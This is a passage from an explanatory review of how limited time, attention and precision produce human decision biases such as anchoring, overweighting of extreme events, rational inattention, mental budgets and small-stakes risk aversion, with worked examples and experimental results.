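2. Accept the change if the new number is more plausible than the current one. If it is less plausible, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two plausibilities, so a number half as plausible gets accepted half the time.
3. Repeat this for a certain number of steps, set so that the expected cost of error plus the cost of time is as low as possible.

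This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard tool in statistics. If it runs long enough, it visits each number in proportion to how plausible the agent finds it, and the starting point no longer matters. Statisticians often run it for thousands of steps and discard the early ones. If it stops sooner, the average estimate lies between the anchor and the centre of the agent's beliefs.

The early steps remove most of the bias, because each step shrinks the average remaining distance by a roughly constant proportion. Suppose the anchor is 100 units away and each step removes a fifth of what remains. After 11 steps about 8.6 units are left, and the twelfth would remove another 1.7. If the penalty for taking a step is equivalent to 2 units of error, the agent should stop after 11 and accept a bias of about 8.6 units towards the anchor. A smaller penalty would justify more steps and leave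 less bias. Lieder and colleagues found that about ten steps or fewer were best over a wide range of penalties.

They tested the model on an earlier experiment by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, in which 54 people estimated six quantities, including Mars's orbit and the freezing point of vodka. The model had one adjustable number, the penalty for a step relative to the penalty for an error. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average adjustments, but there were only six averages to fit. A more useful check was an experiment in which some people had to remember eight letters while they made their estimates. The people remembering letters anchored more strongly, and the step penalty that best fitted their answers was 0.31, compared with 0.18 for people with nothing to remember.

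Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, then varied the penalties for time and error directly. Participants saw when a traveller reached a bus stop and predicted when the bus would leave. They lost points for every second they took in some rounds, for errors in others, and for both or neither in the rest. In the first experiment, participants found their own starting point, or anchor. In the second, they first had to say whether the bus would leave before or after a time the experimenters had picked. The table shows how far the predictions moved from the anchor towards the actual departure time.

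| What lost points | Own anchor (24 people) | Supplied anchor (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

People adjusted more when errors were penalized heavily and less when time was penalized heavily, as the model predicts. The differences between rows are better evidence than the percentages, because buses run late at random and even a forecaster with no anchor would score below 100 percent. The experiments used only two levels of each penalty, so they don't show whether people vary the number of steps gradually or just switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

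Some psychologists don't accept that adjustment explains anchoring. They think that comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, and that these facts then shape the estimate. This would explain why paying people to be accurate has often failed to reduce the effect of supplied anchors. Epley and Gilovich concluded that people adjust only from anchors they come up with themselves. Lieder and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that one process explains the effects of both kinds of anchor, and the bus experiments support their argument. But *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites studies that found no adjustment in the standard task. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* also reports that waking people in the night did not make them anchor more, which is surprising if adjustment takes effort.

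Anchoring produces an inconsistency, rather than just an error, when the same agent gives two answers to one question because it started from two different numbers. No single probability assignment can produce both answers. In the second bus experiment, people predicted departures about two minutes later on average after a high anchor than after a low one. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because people may take the number in a question as a hint about the answer. That justification doesn't apply to Tversky and Kahneman's original demonstration, in which the number came from a wheel of fortune spun in front of the participants and still affected their estimates of how many African countries were in the United Nations.

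### Why extreme outcomes come to mind

Sampling outcomes in proportion to their probability works badly when a rare outcome matters a great deal. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, by Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, uses the example of Russian roulette, where playing gains one unit of utility with probability 5/6 and loses a billion with probability 1/6. An agent that samples this way needs 51 samples to be 99.99 percent sure of considering death at least once. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, it would need almost 700,000 samples for an even chance of considering it.

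Their alternative is utility-weighted sampling. The agent draws each outcome *o* with a probability proportional to

p(o) × |u(o)|,

where p(o) is the outcome's probability and u(o) is how much the agent gains or loses by it compared with the alternative. When it estimates an option's value, it corrects for this by giving each sampled outcome a weight of 1 ÷ |u(o)|. When it chooses between two options, the whole procedure reduces to counting how many imagined outcomes favour each one.

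Suppose an agent can have $1 for certain or a ticket with a 10 percent chance of gaining $99 and a 90 percent chance of losing $1. The ticket is worth $9 on average. An agent that averages two samples drawn at the true probabilities will take the ticket only if at least one sample is a win, which happens 19 percent of the time. Utility-weighted sampling multiplies each outcome's probability by how much the outcome differs from the sure dollar. Winning is $98 better, so its weight is 0.1 × 98 = 9.8, and losing is $2 worse, so its weight is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The agent then draws a win 84 percent of the time, so it makes the right choice that often with a single sample.

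However, the agent's estimates are biased, because the correction works fully only with many samples. In Russian roulette, a single sample will almost certainly be death, so the agent will estimate the expected loss at a billion, six times too high, but still make the right decision. Lieder and colleagues show that when an agent can draw only a few samples, this bias is worth accepting because the estimates vary much less.

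They tested the idea by asking people how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015. The more extreme people considered an event, the more they tended to overestimate it. They overestimated murders about 160-fold and divorces by 27 percent. This is weak evidence on its own, because the extreme events were also rarer and people tend to overestimate rare events of any kind. Christopher Madan and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment where participants repeatedly chose between doors to win or lose points, and each risky door had two equally likely outcomes. People still overestimated how often the extreme outcomes occurred, and those outcomes tended to come to mind first. Selective news coverage, another common explanation for such overestimates, can't explain these results because participants saw the outcomes themselves.

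Overestimating murders is only an error, but the same sampling method also makes agents break the independence axiom. In the Allais paradox, people choose between these lotteries:

- A 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing, or $2,400 for certain.
- A 33 percent chance of $2,500, or a 34 percent chance of $2,400.

Most people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. The pairs differ only in that both options in the first include an extra 66 percent chance of $2,400, which should not affect the choice under the independence axiom. With utility-weighted sampling, the 1 percent chance of missing out on $2,400 makes up 42 percent of the imagined outcomes in the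 first pair. The other 58 percent favour the gamble by only $100, and Lieder and colleagues assume that the agent values outcomes too imprecisely to detect such a small difference reliably. In the second pair, the large gains and losses nearly balance.

The predicted reversal is much weaker than the one people show. In simulations with ten samples, the agent took the certain $2,400 in one choice 56 percent of the time and the chance of $2,500 in the other just over 50 percent of the time. Lieder and colleagues say that fewer samples would have brought the predictions closer to the data.

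Across 60 choices from a prediction tournament, the choice rates predicted by utility-weighted sampling had a correlation of 0.88 with people's. A version of prospect theory with random variation in choices did better, with a correlation of 0.92 and less than half the average squared error. Both theories could be right, because prospect theory describes how people distort probabilities but doesn't derive the distortion from the time and effort that thinking takes. A harder problem for utility-weighted sampling is that people who learn about a gamble by trying it out often give rare outcomes too little weight, as they would if they drew a few samples according to the outcomes' actual probabilities.

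### Why probabilities don't add up

An agent can also use samples to estimate a probability. The obvious method, reporting the share of samples in which the event happens, is unreliable with few samples. For example, someone who imagines two days and sees rain on both would report that rain is certain.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, proposed that people correct for this by starting from a mild assumption that the probability could be anything. If an event happens in *S* out of *N* samples, the agent reports

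(S + β) ÷ (N + 2β),

where β sets how strong the starting assumption is. When β is 1, the agent behaves as if it had already seen the event happen once and fail to happen once. With four samples, it would then report an average of 23 percent for an event with a true probability of 10 percent, and 77 percent for one with a true probability of 90 percent. If all probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the correction reduces the average squared error by a third.

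Pulling estimates towards 50 percent makes them more accurate but also incoherent. The agent's estimates for an event and its opposite still add up to 100 percent on average, because it pulls both by the same amount. But if there are three equally likely outcomes and exactly one must happen, the agent will report an average of 39 percent for each, or 117 percent in total. The probabilities of these outcomes must add up to 100 percent, so the estimates are inconsistent and not just inaccurate. They would still be inconsistent if the agent used the same four samples for all three.

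The model can also explain the conjunction error, which Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated with a description of a politically active woman called Linda. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. An agent that draws separate samples for the two questions will sometimes make this mistake by chance. It will make the mistake most of the time only if it draws fewer samples for the combination, perhaps because the combination is harder to imagine. Suppose the true probabilities are 5 percent for bank teller and 4 percent for feminist bank teller. With β at 1, ten samples for the first give an average answer of 12.5 percent, and four samples for the second give 19 percent. The conjunction error always violates the probability rules, and an agent that counted both from one set of samples and adjusted the counts in the same way would never make it.

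The best evidence for the model is the pattern of errors in people's judgments. The probability of rain plus the probability of wind should equal the probability of both plus the probability of at least one. The model predicts that people's estimates will satisfy this equation on average, because the adjustments cancel out. It also predicts that their estimates for rain with wind and rain without wind will add up to more than their estimate for rain, because the sum contains two adjustments and the single estimate contains one. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts had already found both results in 2014.

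Costello and Watts instead explained their findings by suggesting that people count remembered cases but misread some of them at random. This predicts the same average answers as Zhu and colleagues' model for single events and for combinations with "and" or "or". If they are right, the incoherence comes from noise and doesn't help the agent. The two theories' predictions differ for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain given that it is windy. In two experiments that included these, Zhu and colleagues found that their model fitted the average answers better. Which theory better fitted the spread of individual answers depended on how many samples they assumed people draw. Tversky and Kahneman explained the Linda problem without sampling, by suggesting that people judge how well Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller.

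## Which biases come from paying for information?

An agent that samples from its beliefs decides how long to think but has little control over what comes to mind. Other agents can choose what to find out. For example, an employer choosing between two job applicants will probably ask only the few questions most likely to change the decision. The theory of rational inattention describes an agent that makes the best choice of what to learn, given that learning anything takes effort. The agent's mistakes depend on what it expected before it started looking.

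The economist Christopher Sims developed the theory in a series of papers from 1998 onwards, partly to explain why prices and spending respond slowly to news that anybody could look up. Earlier economists had also studied agents who pay for information, but usually gave them a short list of things they could learn. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) explains that Sims's agent can learn anything, as precisely or as vaguely as it likes. *Choice Simplification* (Kőszegi and Matějka, 2020) points out that the cost of information can also represent the effort of working out what known facts imply.

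### What a unit of information costs

Sims measured information by how much it reduces uncertainty, and uncertainty by entropy. If the possible states of the world have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of the agent's beliefs is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all the states are equally likely. Mutual information is the entropy of the agent's beliefs before learning minus the average entropy afterwards. The agent loses λ (lambda) in utility for each unit of mutual information. One justification for this penalty is that mutual information is proportional to the average number of yes-or-no questions the agent would need to ask to learn that much.

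The agent's problem has two stages. First it decides what to learn, knowing how it would act on each possible finding. Then it sees the finding, updates its beliefs and takes the option with the highest expected value. It makes the first decision so as to maximize

E[value of the option taken] − λ × mutual information.

Suppose one of the two applicants is worth 1 to the employer and the other 0. The employer thinks each is equally likely to be the better one, and λ is 1. The table shows what the employer gains by learning enough to choose correctly a given share of the time.

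| Correct choices | Gain over guessing | Cost of information | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 73% | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.19 |

The employer does best by learning enough to be right 73 percent of the time. Removing all doubt would cost 0.69 and gain only 0.50.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, found the general solution. Let vᵢ be the true value of option *i*, and let qᵢ be its average choice probability, which is how often the agent would choose it across all the situations it considers possible. Then the chance that the agent chooses option *i* is proportional to

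qᵢ × exp(vᵢ ÷ λ).

This is a version of the logit formula, which economists have long used to describe choices that look partly random. In the standard formula, all the qᵢ are equal. If the applicants' values are 1 and 0, λ is 1, and their averages are equal, the better applicant has a 73 percent chance of getting the job, as in the table. If the better applicant's average is 0.2 and the other's is 0.8, that chance falls to 40 percent. With these averages, cutting λ to 0.2 raises it to 97 percent.

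These last two figures hold the averages fixed to show what each part of the formula does. In the full theory, the agent also chooses the averages optimally, and they change with λ and with what the agent expects.

### Expectations and ignored options

Now suppose the employer thinks applicant A has a 60 percent chance of being the better one, perhaps because A went to a familiar university. With λ at 1, the optimal strategy hires A about 72 percent of the time overall and B about 28 percent. A gets the job 87 percent of the time when A is the better applicant, but B gets it only 52 percent of the time when B is better. Even if the employer's expectation is accurate, it makes the employer much more likely to reject the better applicant when that applicant is B.

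If A's chance of being better is above 73 percent, the employer learns nothing and always hires A. If that chance is 75 percent, B would be the better choice a quarter of the time but would never get the job. If λ fell to 0.5, the employer would ask questions and would hire B 61 percent of the time when B was better. Economists call this bias attention discrimination, and Maćkowiak and colleagues note that it makes other forms of discrimination worse.

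An agent may even ignore an option that is as good as the others on average. In one of Matějka and McKay's examples, a traveller can take a train worth 0.5 for certain, a red bus or a blue bus. Each bus is equally likely to be fast, which is worth 1, or slow, which is worth 0. Suppose the buses' speeds have a correlation of −0.4 and λ is 0.4. The train is then the best choice 15 percent of the time, when both buses are slow. But the traveller never takes it, because finding out which bus is faster is a better use of attention than finding out whether both are slow.

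The same model avoids an error in the standard logit formula. Suppose the traveller knows that the two buses always run at the same speed. The standard formula gives each bus and the train a one-third chance, which implies that painting half the buses another colour would take passengers away from the train. A rationally inattentive traveller treats the two buses as one option and still takes the train half the time.

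The employer and the traveller each act on what they know, using one utility function and one set of probabilities, so their decisions so far are consistent. Inconsistencies appear when a change in the options changes what is worth learning.

### When an extra option helps an old one

Adding an option to a menu should never make an agent more likely to choose one of the options already there. This holds for any agent whose tastes vary at random but who knows the same things whatever the menu. Matějka and McKay show that it can fail for a rationally inattentive agent. Their example has two states of the world and three options:

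| | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Option 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Option 3 | Y | −Y |

Suppose state 1 has a 70 percent chance, λ is 1 and the agent can choose only between the first two options. Option 2 is worth 0.5 for certain, and option 1 is worth 0.3 on average. Knowing the state would let the agent switch to option 1 when that was better, which would raise its average payoff by 0.15. But learning the state would subtract 0.61 from that payoff, and partial information would also subtract more than it added. So the agent learns nothing and always takes option 2.

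Option 3, with Y equal to 5, is very good in state 1 and very bad in state 2. Once this option is available, the agent has to find out which state it is in, and it can use the answer for the other options too. In state 2 it now takes option 1 about 99 percent of the time, although it never took option 1 before option 3 was added.

An observer of these choices who didn't know what the agent had learned would see it prefer option 2 to option 1 and then, in the same state, option 1 to option 2. No single utility function and probability assignment can produce both preferences if the agent's knowledge is the same both times. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that choices can violate transitivity for the same reason, because each pair of options may lead the agent to learn something different. Other explanations of such menu effects rely on noise in how the agent perceives values and don't require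 the agent to choose what to learn.

### Inertia

What an agent learned last time also affects what it is worth learning now. *Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2016) studies an agent that makes the same kind of choice repeatedly while the world changes. Its simplest case has two periods and two equally likely states. The agent earns 1 in each period if its action matches the state, and λ is 1. If the state has less than about a 16 percent chance of changing between the periods, the agent learns only in the first period and then repeats its action.

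With a 10 percent chance that the state changes, for example, the agent learns enough to be right 86 percent of the time in the first period. If there were only one period, it would learn enough to be right 73 percent of the time, but here it can use the information twice. In the second period, it is already confident enough that checking whether the state has changed isn't worthwhile, and it is right 79 percent of the time.

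This looks like status quo bias, the tendency to stick with an earlier choice, although the agent loses nothing by switching. If the two states were independent, it would change its action half the time. The agent behaves as if switching carried a penalty that depends on how often the world changes and what is at stake.

An economist who mistook this for a fixed cost of switching would make wrong predictions. Steiner and colleagues give the example of John Rust's 1987 model of when a bus company replaces its engines. If engines become more expensive, the company will buy fewer and also check less often whether a bus needs a new one. A model with a fixed cost of replacement captures only the first effect, so it predicts too small a fall in sales. Subsidies for moving house might likewise have a larger effect than economists would predict from how rarely people move, because they would also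 give people more reason to find out about jobs elsewhere.

Steiner and colleagues also found that free information can make an agent's choices worse. Suppose the periods go on forever, the state has a 30 percent chance of changing each period, and the agent values each period 10 percent less than the one before. If the agent never finds out whether it was right, it pays for enough information to be right 76 percent of the time. If it learns the true state for free after each choice, it is right only 73 percent of the time, because the free answer will help with its next choice, which gives it less reason to pay for information now. It is still better off overall, since it pays for less information.

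### Mental budgets

Many households set aside fixed sums for different purposes, and some used to keep the money in separate envelopes or tin cans. This is odd because a dollar saved on clothes could pay for a theatre ticket. Kőszegi and Matějka explain it with a person who divides spending between two things, such as restaurant dinners and plays. How much the person would enjoy each one this month varies independently, and the person has time to answer only one of four questions:

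- How much would I enjoy dinners?
- How much would I enjoy plays?
- Which would I enjoy more?
- How much would I enjoy the two together?

If dinners and plays are substitutes, so that having more of one makes the other less valuable, the third question is the most useful because its answer may lead the person to move a lot of money from one to the other. With a moderate degree of substitution (0.5 on a scale where 1 means the two are interchangeable), its answer is worth three times as much as the answer to the fourth. But knowing which is better gives no information about how good both are, so the person spends the same total every month and changes only how to divide it.

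If the goods are complements (each makes the other more valuable), the fourth question is the most useful. The person then varies the total but always buys the two goods in equal amounts. Kőszegi and Matějka suggest this is why some people divide their retirement savings equally among whatever funds their employer offers.

In the general version of the model, the person can learn anything but gives up λ in utility for each unit of information. Suppose the enjoyment of each of the same two goods has a variance of 1. When λ is 1, the person's response to a change in which good is better is on average half as large as it would be if λ were zero, and total spending doesn't respond to anything the person would have to think about. When λ is 0.2, the response to which good is better is 90 percent of its full size, and the response of total spending is 70 percent. The fixed budget loosens as λ falls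 and disappears when λ is zero.

The budget is inconsistent because the person responds fully to changes that take no thought to notice. An obvious improvement in both dinners and plays makes the person spend more on them, but the same improvement leaves spending unchanged if noticing it takes thought. Kőszegi and Matějka could not think of any standard utility function that would keep the total fixed while the division between dinners and plays varied smoothly.

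This is a form of choice bracketing, but its cause differs from the one in Camara's theorems, where combining the decisions takes too much computation. In *A Theory of Narrow Thinking*, Lian (2020) proposes a third cause, that people make each decision with different information in mind and so find it hard to coordinate their decisions. This produces something like mental accounting without explicit budgets.

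Xavier Gabaix's sparsity model is a simpler theory of the same kind. The agent starts with a default value for each feature of a situation and decides how much attention to pay to any departure from it. An agent that gives a $10 price rise an attention weight of 0.3 acts as if the price had risen by $3, and one that gives it a weight of zero ignores it. The agent chooses these weights by balancing a penalty on attention against roughly how much it would lose by getting each feature wrong. A sparse agent makes the same choice every time it faces the same situation, whereas a rationally inattentive agent may respond too much on one occasion and too little on another. The sparsity model is easier to apply to problems with many variables, but the agent can only choose how much attention to pay to each feature on a list.

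### What the theory rules out

Even if an economist can assume any cost of information, the theory still excludes some behaviour. Caplin and Dean (2014) worked out exactly which in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*. They assumed that an observer knows how often a person chooses each option in each state of the world. Some cost of information can explain those choices if and only if they meet two conditions.

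The first is "no improving action switches", which means that the person makes the best use of whatever they have learned. Suppose a person is betting on which of two states is true, and state 1 has an 85 percent chance. The person bets correctly 80 percent of the time in either state. When they bet on state 2, state 1 is true 59 percent of the time. No cost of information can explain this mistake, because switching all of those bets to state 1 would raise the success rate to 85 percent without any further learning.

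The second condition is "no improving attention cycles", which means that the person could not do better by swapping what they learn between problems. In Caplin and Dean's example, there are two equally likely states and two problems:

- In the first, a correct choice earns 10 in state 1 and 20 in state 2, and the person is right two-thirds of the time.
- In the second, a correct choice earns 10 in either state, and the person is right three-quarters of the time.

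The person earns an average of 10 in the first problem and 7.5 in the second, or 17.5 in total. If they had used the better information in the first problem and the worse information in the second, they would have earned 11.25 and 6.67, or about 17.92. This swap would not have changed the total cost of information, whatever that cost was, so the person cannot have chosen information optimally.

Caplin and Dean tested both conditions on students at New York University. Each student saw screens of 100 red and blue balls and chose between options whose payoffs depended on the number of red ones. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count the balls could always choose correctly. The students faced each problem 50 times, and one of their choices, picked at random, determined their pay.

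In the first experiment, 46 students had to tell 49 red balls from 51. They were right 62 percent of the time when a correct answer paid $2 and 77 percent when it paid $30. This improvement is evidence against theories in which people's attention is fixed or there is a fixed limit on how much they can take in. Only one student significantly violated the first condition, and 83 percent showed no significant violation of the second.

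The second experiment recreated Matějka and McKay's example with money. Students could take $23 for certain or choose an option that paid $21 in the first state and $25 in the second. They chose that option 23 percent of the time in the second state. This rose to 39 percent when Caplin and Dean added a third option that paid $40 in the first state and nothing in the second. The students fitted the theory less well here, with 65 percent showing no significant violation of the second condition.

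In the third experiment, 24 students saw 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls, and the reward for telling 29 from 31 could differ from the reward for telling 69 from 71. When telling 69 from 71 paid $10, students told 29 from 31 correctly 75 percent of the time if that also paid $10, and 64 percent of the time if it paid $1. They seem to have put more effort into the pair that paid more.

These tests are fairly easy to pass. In the first experiment, the second condition required only that students not become less accurate as the reward rose. Passing also doesn't prove that people use their attention well. A person who thought counting was twice as tiring as it really is would count too little but still satisfy both conditions, because their choices would be consistent with that belief.

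*Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) found signs of this kind of mistake. People were asked how much they would pay to make a task less demanding, with varying rewards for doing it accurately. They offered more when the reward was higher, but the increase was smaller than it would be if they understood how much effort attention takes them. Experience and feedback did not always correct this. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) used millions of moves from online chess, where time spent on one move leaves less for the rest. Skilled players divided their time about as well as the theory requires. Weaker players spent too long on their moves, and players departed further from the theory when they had less time. The theory may therefore describe practised agents better than beginners.

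### Does the price have to be mutual information?

The two conditions allow any cost of information. Sims's cost, which is proportional to mutual information, leads to much more precise predictions, but some of them are wrong. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2023) concluded that people adjust their attention to incentives as the general theory predicts, but not as Sims's cost predicts.

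One problem with the logit formula is that people respond to rewards more weakly than it implies. In an experiment in the 2017 version of Dean and Neligh's paper, a correct answer raised the chance of winning $40 by between 5 and 95 percentage points. If a person is right 67 percent of the time for 5 points, the formula implies that they should almost never be wrong for 95. On average, people's accuracy rose only from 67 to 75 percent. Averages can mislead because people differ in how hard they find the task, so Dean and Neligh also compared each person's accuracy at different rewards. Of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the formula implies in 66 and significantly faster in 8.

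Another problem is that mutual information ignores how similar two states look. A model based on it predicts that, if the payoffs are the same, people can tell 51 red balls from 50 as easily as 60 from 50, but in fact 51 is harder to tell from 50. The prediction was roughly right in a task where people had to find the most common letter in a grid, which has no such obvious scale of similarity.

A third prediction is that confidence in a choice can stay the same when the odds beforehand change. The employer in the earlier example is 73 percent sure of having picked the better applicant whichever one gets the job, and this stays true as A's chance of being better rises from 50 to 60 or 70 percent. Dean and Neligh found that people's confidence, as inferred from their choices, stayed about the same when they raised the chance of one state from 50 to 60 percent, but not when they raised it to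 75 or 85 percent. Still, few people ignored the odds altogether. Even at 85 percent, only 11 percent of people significantly violated the first of Caplin and Dean's conditions.

The logit formula and the exact figures in the hiring example depend on using mutual information to measure the effort of learning, which doesn't quite fit people. The inconsistencies depend on this measure much less. Adding an option can lead people to choose an existing one more often whenever it makes a fact worth learning that wasn't before. In one state in Dean and Neligh's experiment, it raised the share of people choosing an existing option from 28 to 56 percent. According to Maćkowiak and colleagues, ignored options and mental budgets require an agent that is free to choose what to learn, but they don't require this particular measure of effort. The example with dinners and plays doesn't use mutual information,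 since the person picks one question out of four.

The results on inertia are less secure. Steiner and colleagues showed that an agent never gains by learning something before it has a use for it, but their proof needs the assumption that acquiring each unit of mutual information subtracts the same amount from the agent's payoff. If that amount rose as the agent learned more in one period, the agent might spread its learning out, and the 16 percent threshold would change. The agent would still have a reason to repeat old choices, because information about a slowly changing world stays useful after the first decision.

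## Which biases come from imprecise internal values?

After an agent stops gathering information about its options, it still has to hold their values in memory and compare them, which brains do with limited precision. The best policy is to represent the most common values most precisely and to shift each noisy estimate towards the value the agent expected. These practices improve decisions on average but make some choices inconsistent.

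### Spending precision where it is needed

Suppose a person can distinguish only 20 price levels. Half the lunches they see cost between $10 and $14, a quarter cost less, and a quarter cost between $14 and $34. If the person spaced the levels evenly, most lunches would fall into two or three levels. Using every level equally often is better. Ten levels then cover $10 to $14, at 40 cents each, and five cover $14 to $34, at $4 each.

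Neuroscientists call this efficient coding and first used it to explain how eyes and ears adapt to their surroundings. Bhui, Lai and Gershman (2021) explain in *Resource-rational decision making* that, with many levels, this arrangement preserves the most information about the value. It also minimizes mistakes when the person ranks two values from their usual environment.

A dollar off a $12 lunch now crosses at least two levels, while a dollar off a $30 lunch usually crosses none. The person may walk a few blocks for the first saving but not for the second, although the dollar buys the same things either way. The levels also move, so after a year in a city with higher prices, a $16 lunch that used to seem expensive will seem cheap. Economists call this reference dependence and usually model it with a single reference point, but in efficient coding the whole range of familiar values matters.

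Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin found that people chose between lotteries less randomly when the payoffs in the experiment covered a smaller range, as efficient coding predicts. It is less clear whether people use the code that would earn them the most. Bhui and colleagues cite evidence that a simpler process, decision by sampling, described people's choices better than codes designed to maximize accuracy or reward. In decision by sampling, a person compares a value with a few remembered ones and counts how many it exceeds. This process approximates the equal-use code, which makes ranking mistakes rare but doesn't account for how much is lost with each one.

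### Why small bets look worse than they are

Suppose the options an agent meets are worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and its readings contain random noise with a standard deviation of 10. If it reads 150, the option is probably worth less than that, because values so high are rare and noise may have pushed the reading up. If both spreads are bell-shaped, the best estimate is

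k × reading + (1 − k) × expected value, where k = σ² ÷ (σ² + ν²).

σ and ν are the standard deviations of the true values and the noise. In this case k is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8, so the agent should estimate 140. Estimating this way reduces its average squared error from 100 to 80.

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, used this formula to explain why people turn down small bets at better than fair odds. People find it about as hard to tell 100 dots from 110 as to tell 10 from 11, so Khaw and colleagues assumed that the mind registers amounts of money on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equally far apart. The agent in their model wants only to maximize its average wealth. When it chooses between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger one, it takes these steps:

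1. It registers both amounts with some noise.
2. It pulls both towards the amount it usually sees. Doubling an amount then multiplies the agent's typical estimate by 2ᵏ, which is less than 2.
3. It multiplies the estimate of the larger amount by one half and compares the result with the estimate of the sure amount.

At fair odds the larger amount is twice the sure one, so the bet seems worth slightly less than the sure amount and the agent usually refuses it. Khaw and colleagues fitted the model to a person in a 1951 experiment who could pay five cents for an even chance of winning more. They set σ at 0.26 and ν at 0.07 on the logarithmic scale, which makes k about 0.93. The formula implies that the person would accept half the time when the prize is about 10.5 cents. The person's actual threshold was about 10.7 cents, compared with 10 cents at fair odds.

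A utility function for wealth can't easily explain this caution. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that it would imply absurd behaviour with larger stakes. Suppose somebody turns down an even chance of gaining $110 or losing $100, however rich they are. If diminishing returns to wealth are the reason, each extra $210 must reduce the value of a further dollar by at least one-eleventh. Once they were $21,000 richer, a dollar would be worth less than a ten-thousandth as much to them. They would therefore refuse a coin toss that might lose them $2,000, however much they could win. In the noise model, the agent demands the same percentage premium on small bets of any size, which doesn't imply such extreme caution about large ones.

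The model also produces inconsistent choices when the same outcomes are framed as gains or as losses. Suppose one group receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. A second group receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both groups are choosing between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. In problems of this form, Kahneman and Tversky found that most people took the sure amount in the first version and the gamble in the second. An agent that shrinks large amounts more than small ones will do the same, because this makes a large possible gain seem less attractive and a large possible loss seem less bad. If it could register every amount exactly, it would treat the two versions as identical.

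Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 Columbia University students, who each made several hundred choices between a sure amount and a 58 percent chance of a larger one. The sure amounts ranged from $5.55 to $31.40. The model predicts that choices depend only on the ratio of the two payoffs. For 19 of the 20 students, the evidence favoured this over a separate pattern for each sure amount. The model also predicted the choices better than two standard models that add random variation to a utility function. Students whose choices were more random tended to be more averse to risk, as expected if noise causes both. Other researchers repeated the experiment and found that people who were worse at comparing numbers of dots also chose more randomly and avoided risk more.

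Risk attitudes do depend on the stakes in some experiments. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people became more averse to risk when they could win hundreds of real dollars, perhaps because diminishing returns to wealth begin to matter at that scale. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022), Khaw, Li and Woodford asked people how much they would pay for lotteries. The stakes affected how strongly people sought or avoided risk, and sometimes which they did. Khaw and colleagues explain this with a model that adds noise in how people choose a bid, so imprecise values imply the same percentage premium at every stake for simple choices, but not in general.

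### Distorted probabilities

An agent can register probabilities imprecisely too. In an extension of their model, Khaw and colleagues apply the same correction to the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the agent expects even odds on average, and the noise is small, it treats a probability p roughly as

pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

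With k at 0.6, the agent treats a 5 percent chance as 15 percent and a 95 percent chance as 85 percent. It will therefore overpay for lottery tickets and for insurance against unlikely losses. It will also be too cautious about likely gains and too willing to gamble to avoid likely losses. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory includes a probability weighting curve of this shape.

The curve makes the agent violate the independence axiom. Suppose the agent can have $30 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $40. It treats 80 percent as 70, so the gamble seems worth about $28 and it takes the $30. If both chances are divided by four, the choice is between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $40. The agent treats these chances as 34 and 30 percent, so the options seem worth about $10 and $12, and it switches to the larger prize. It switches because it doesn't have to estimate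 the probability of a certain prize.

### Do the same errors appear without risk?

If these biases come from imprecise arithmetic and not from a dislike of risk, they should also appear when nothing is uncertain. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by asking people to value lotteries and riskless "mirrors" of them. If a lottery gives a 10 percent chance of $25, its mirror gives a certain $2.50, described as 10 percent of $25. People valued the two almost identically. They still seemed to overweight small probabilities and fear losses on the mirrors, which had no probabilities and no possible losses. Those who made the largest errors on mirrors also tended to make them on lotteries.

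Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the pattern to a confusing design. Three-quarters of the participants had got at least one comprehension question wrong. Their answers were very noisy, and they favoured plainly worse options five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. Among the remaining quarter, the median valuations of the mirrors did not show the pattern.

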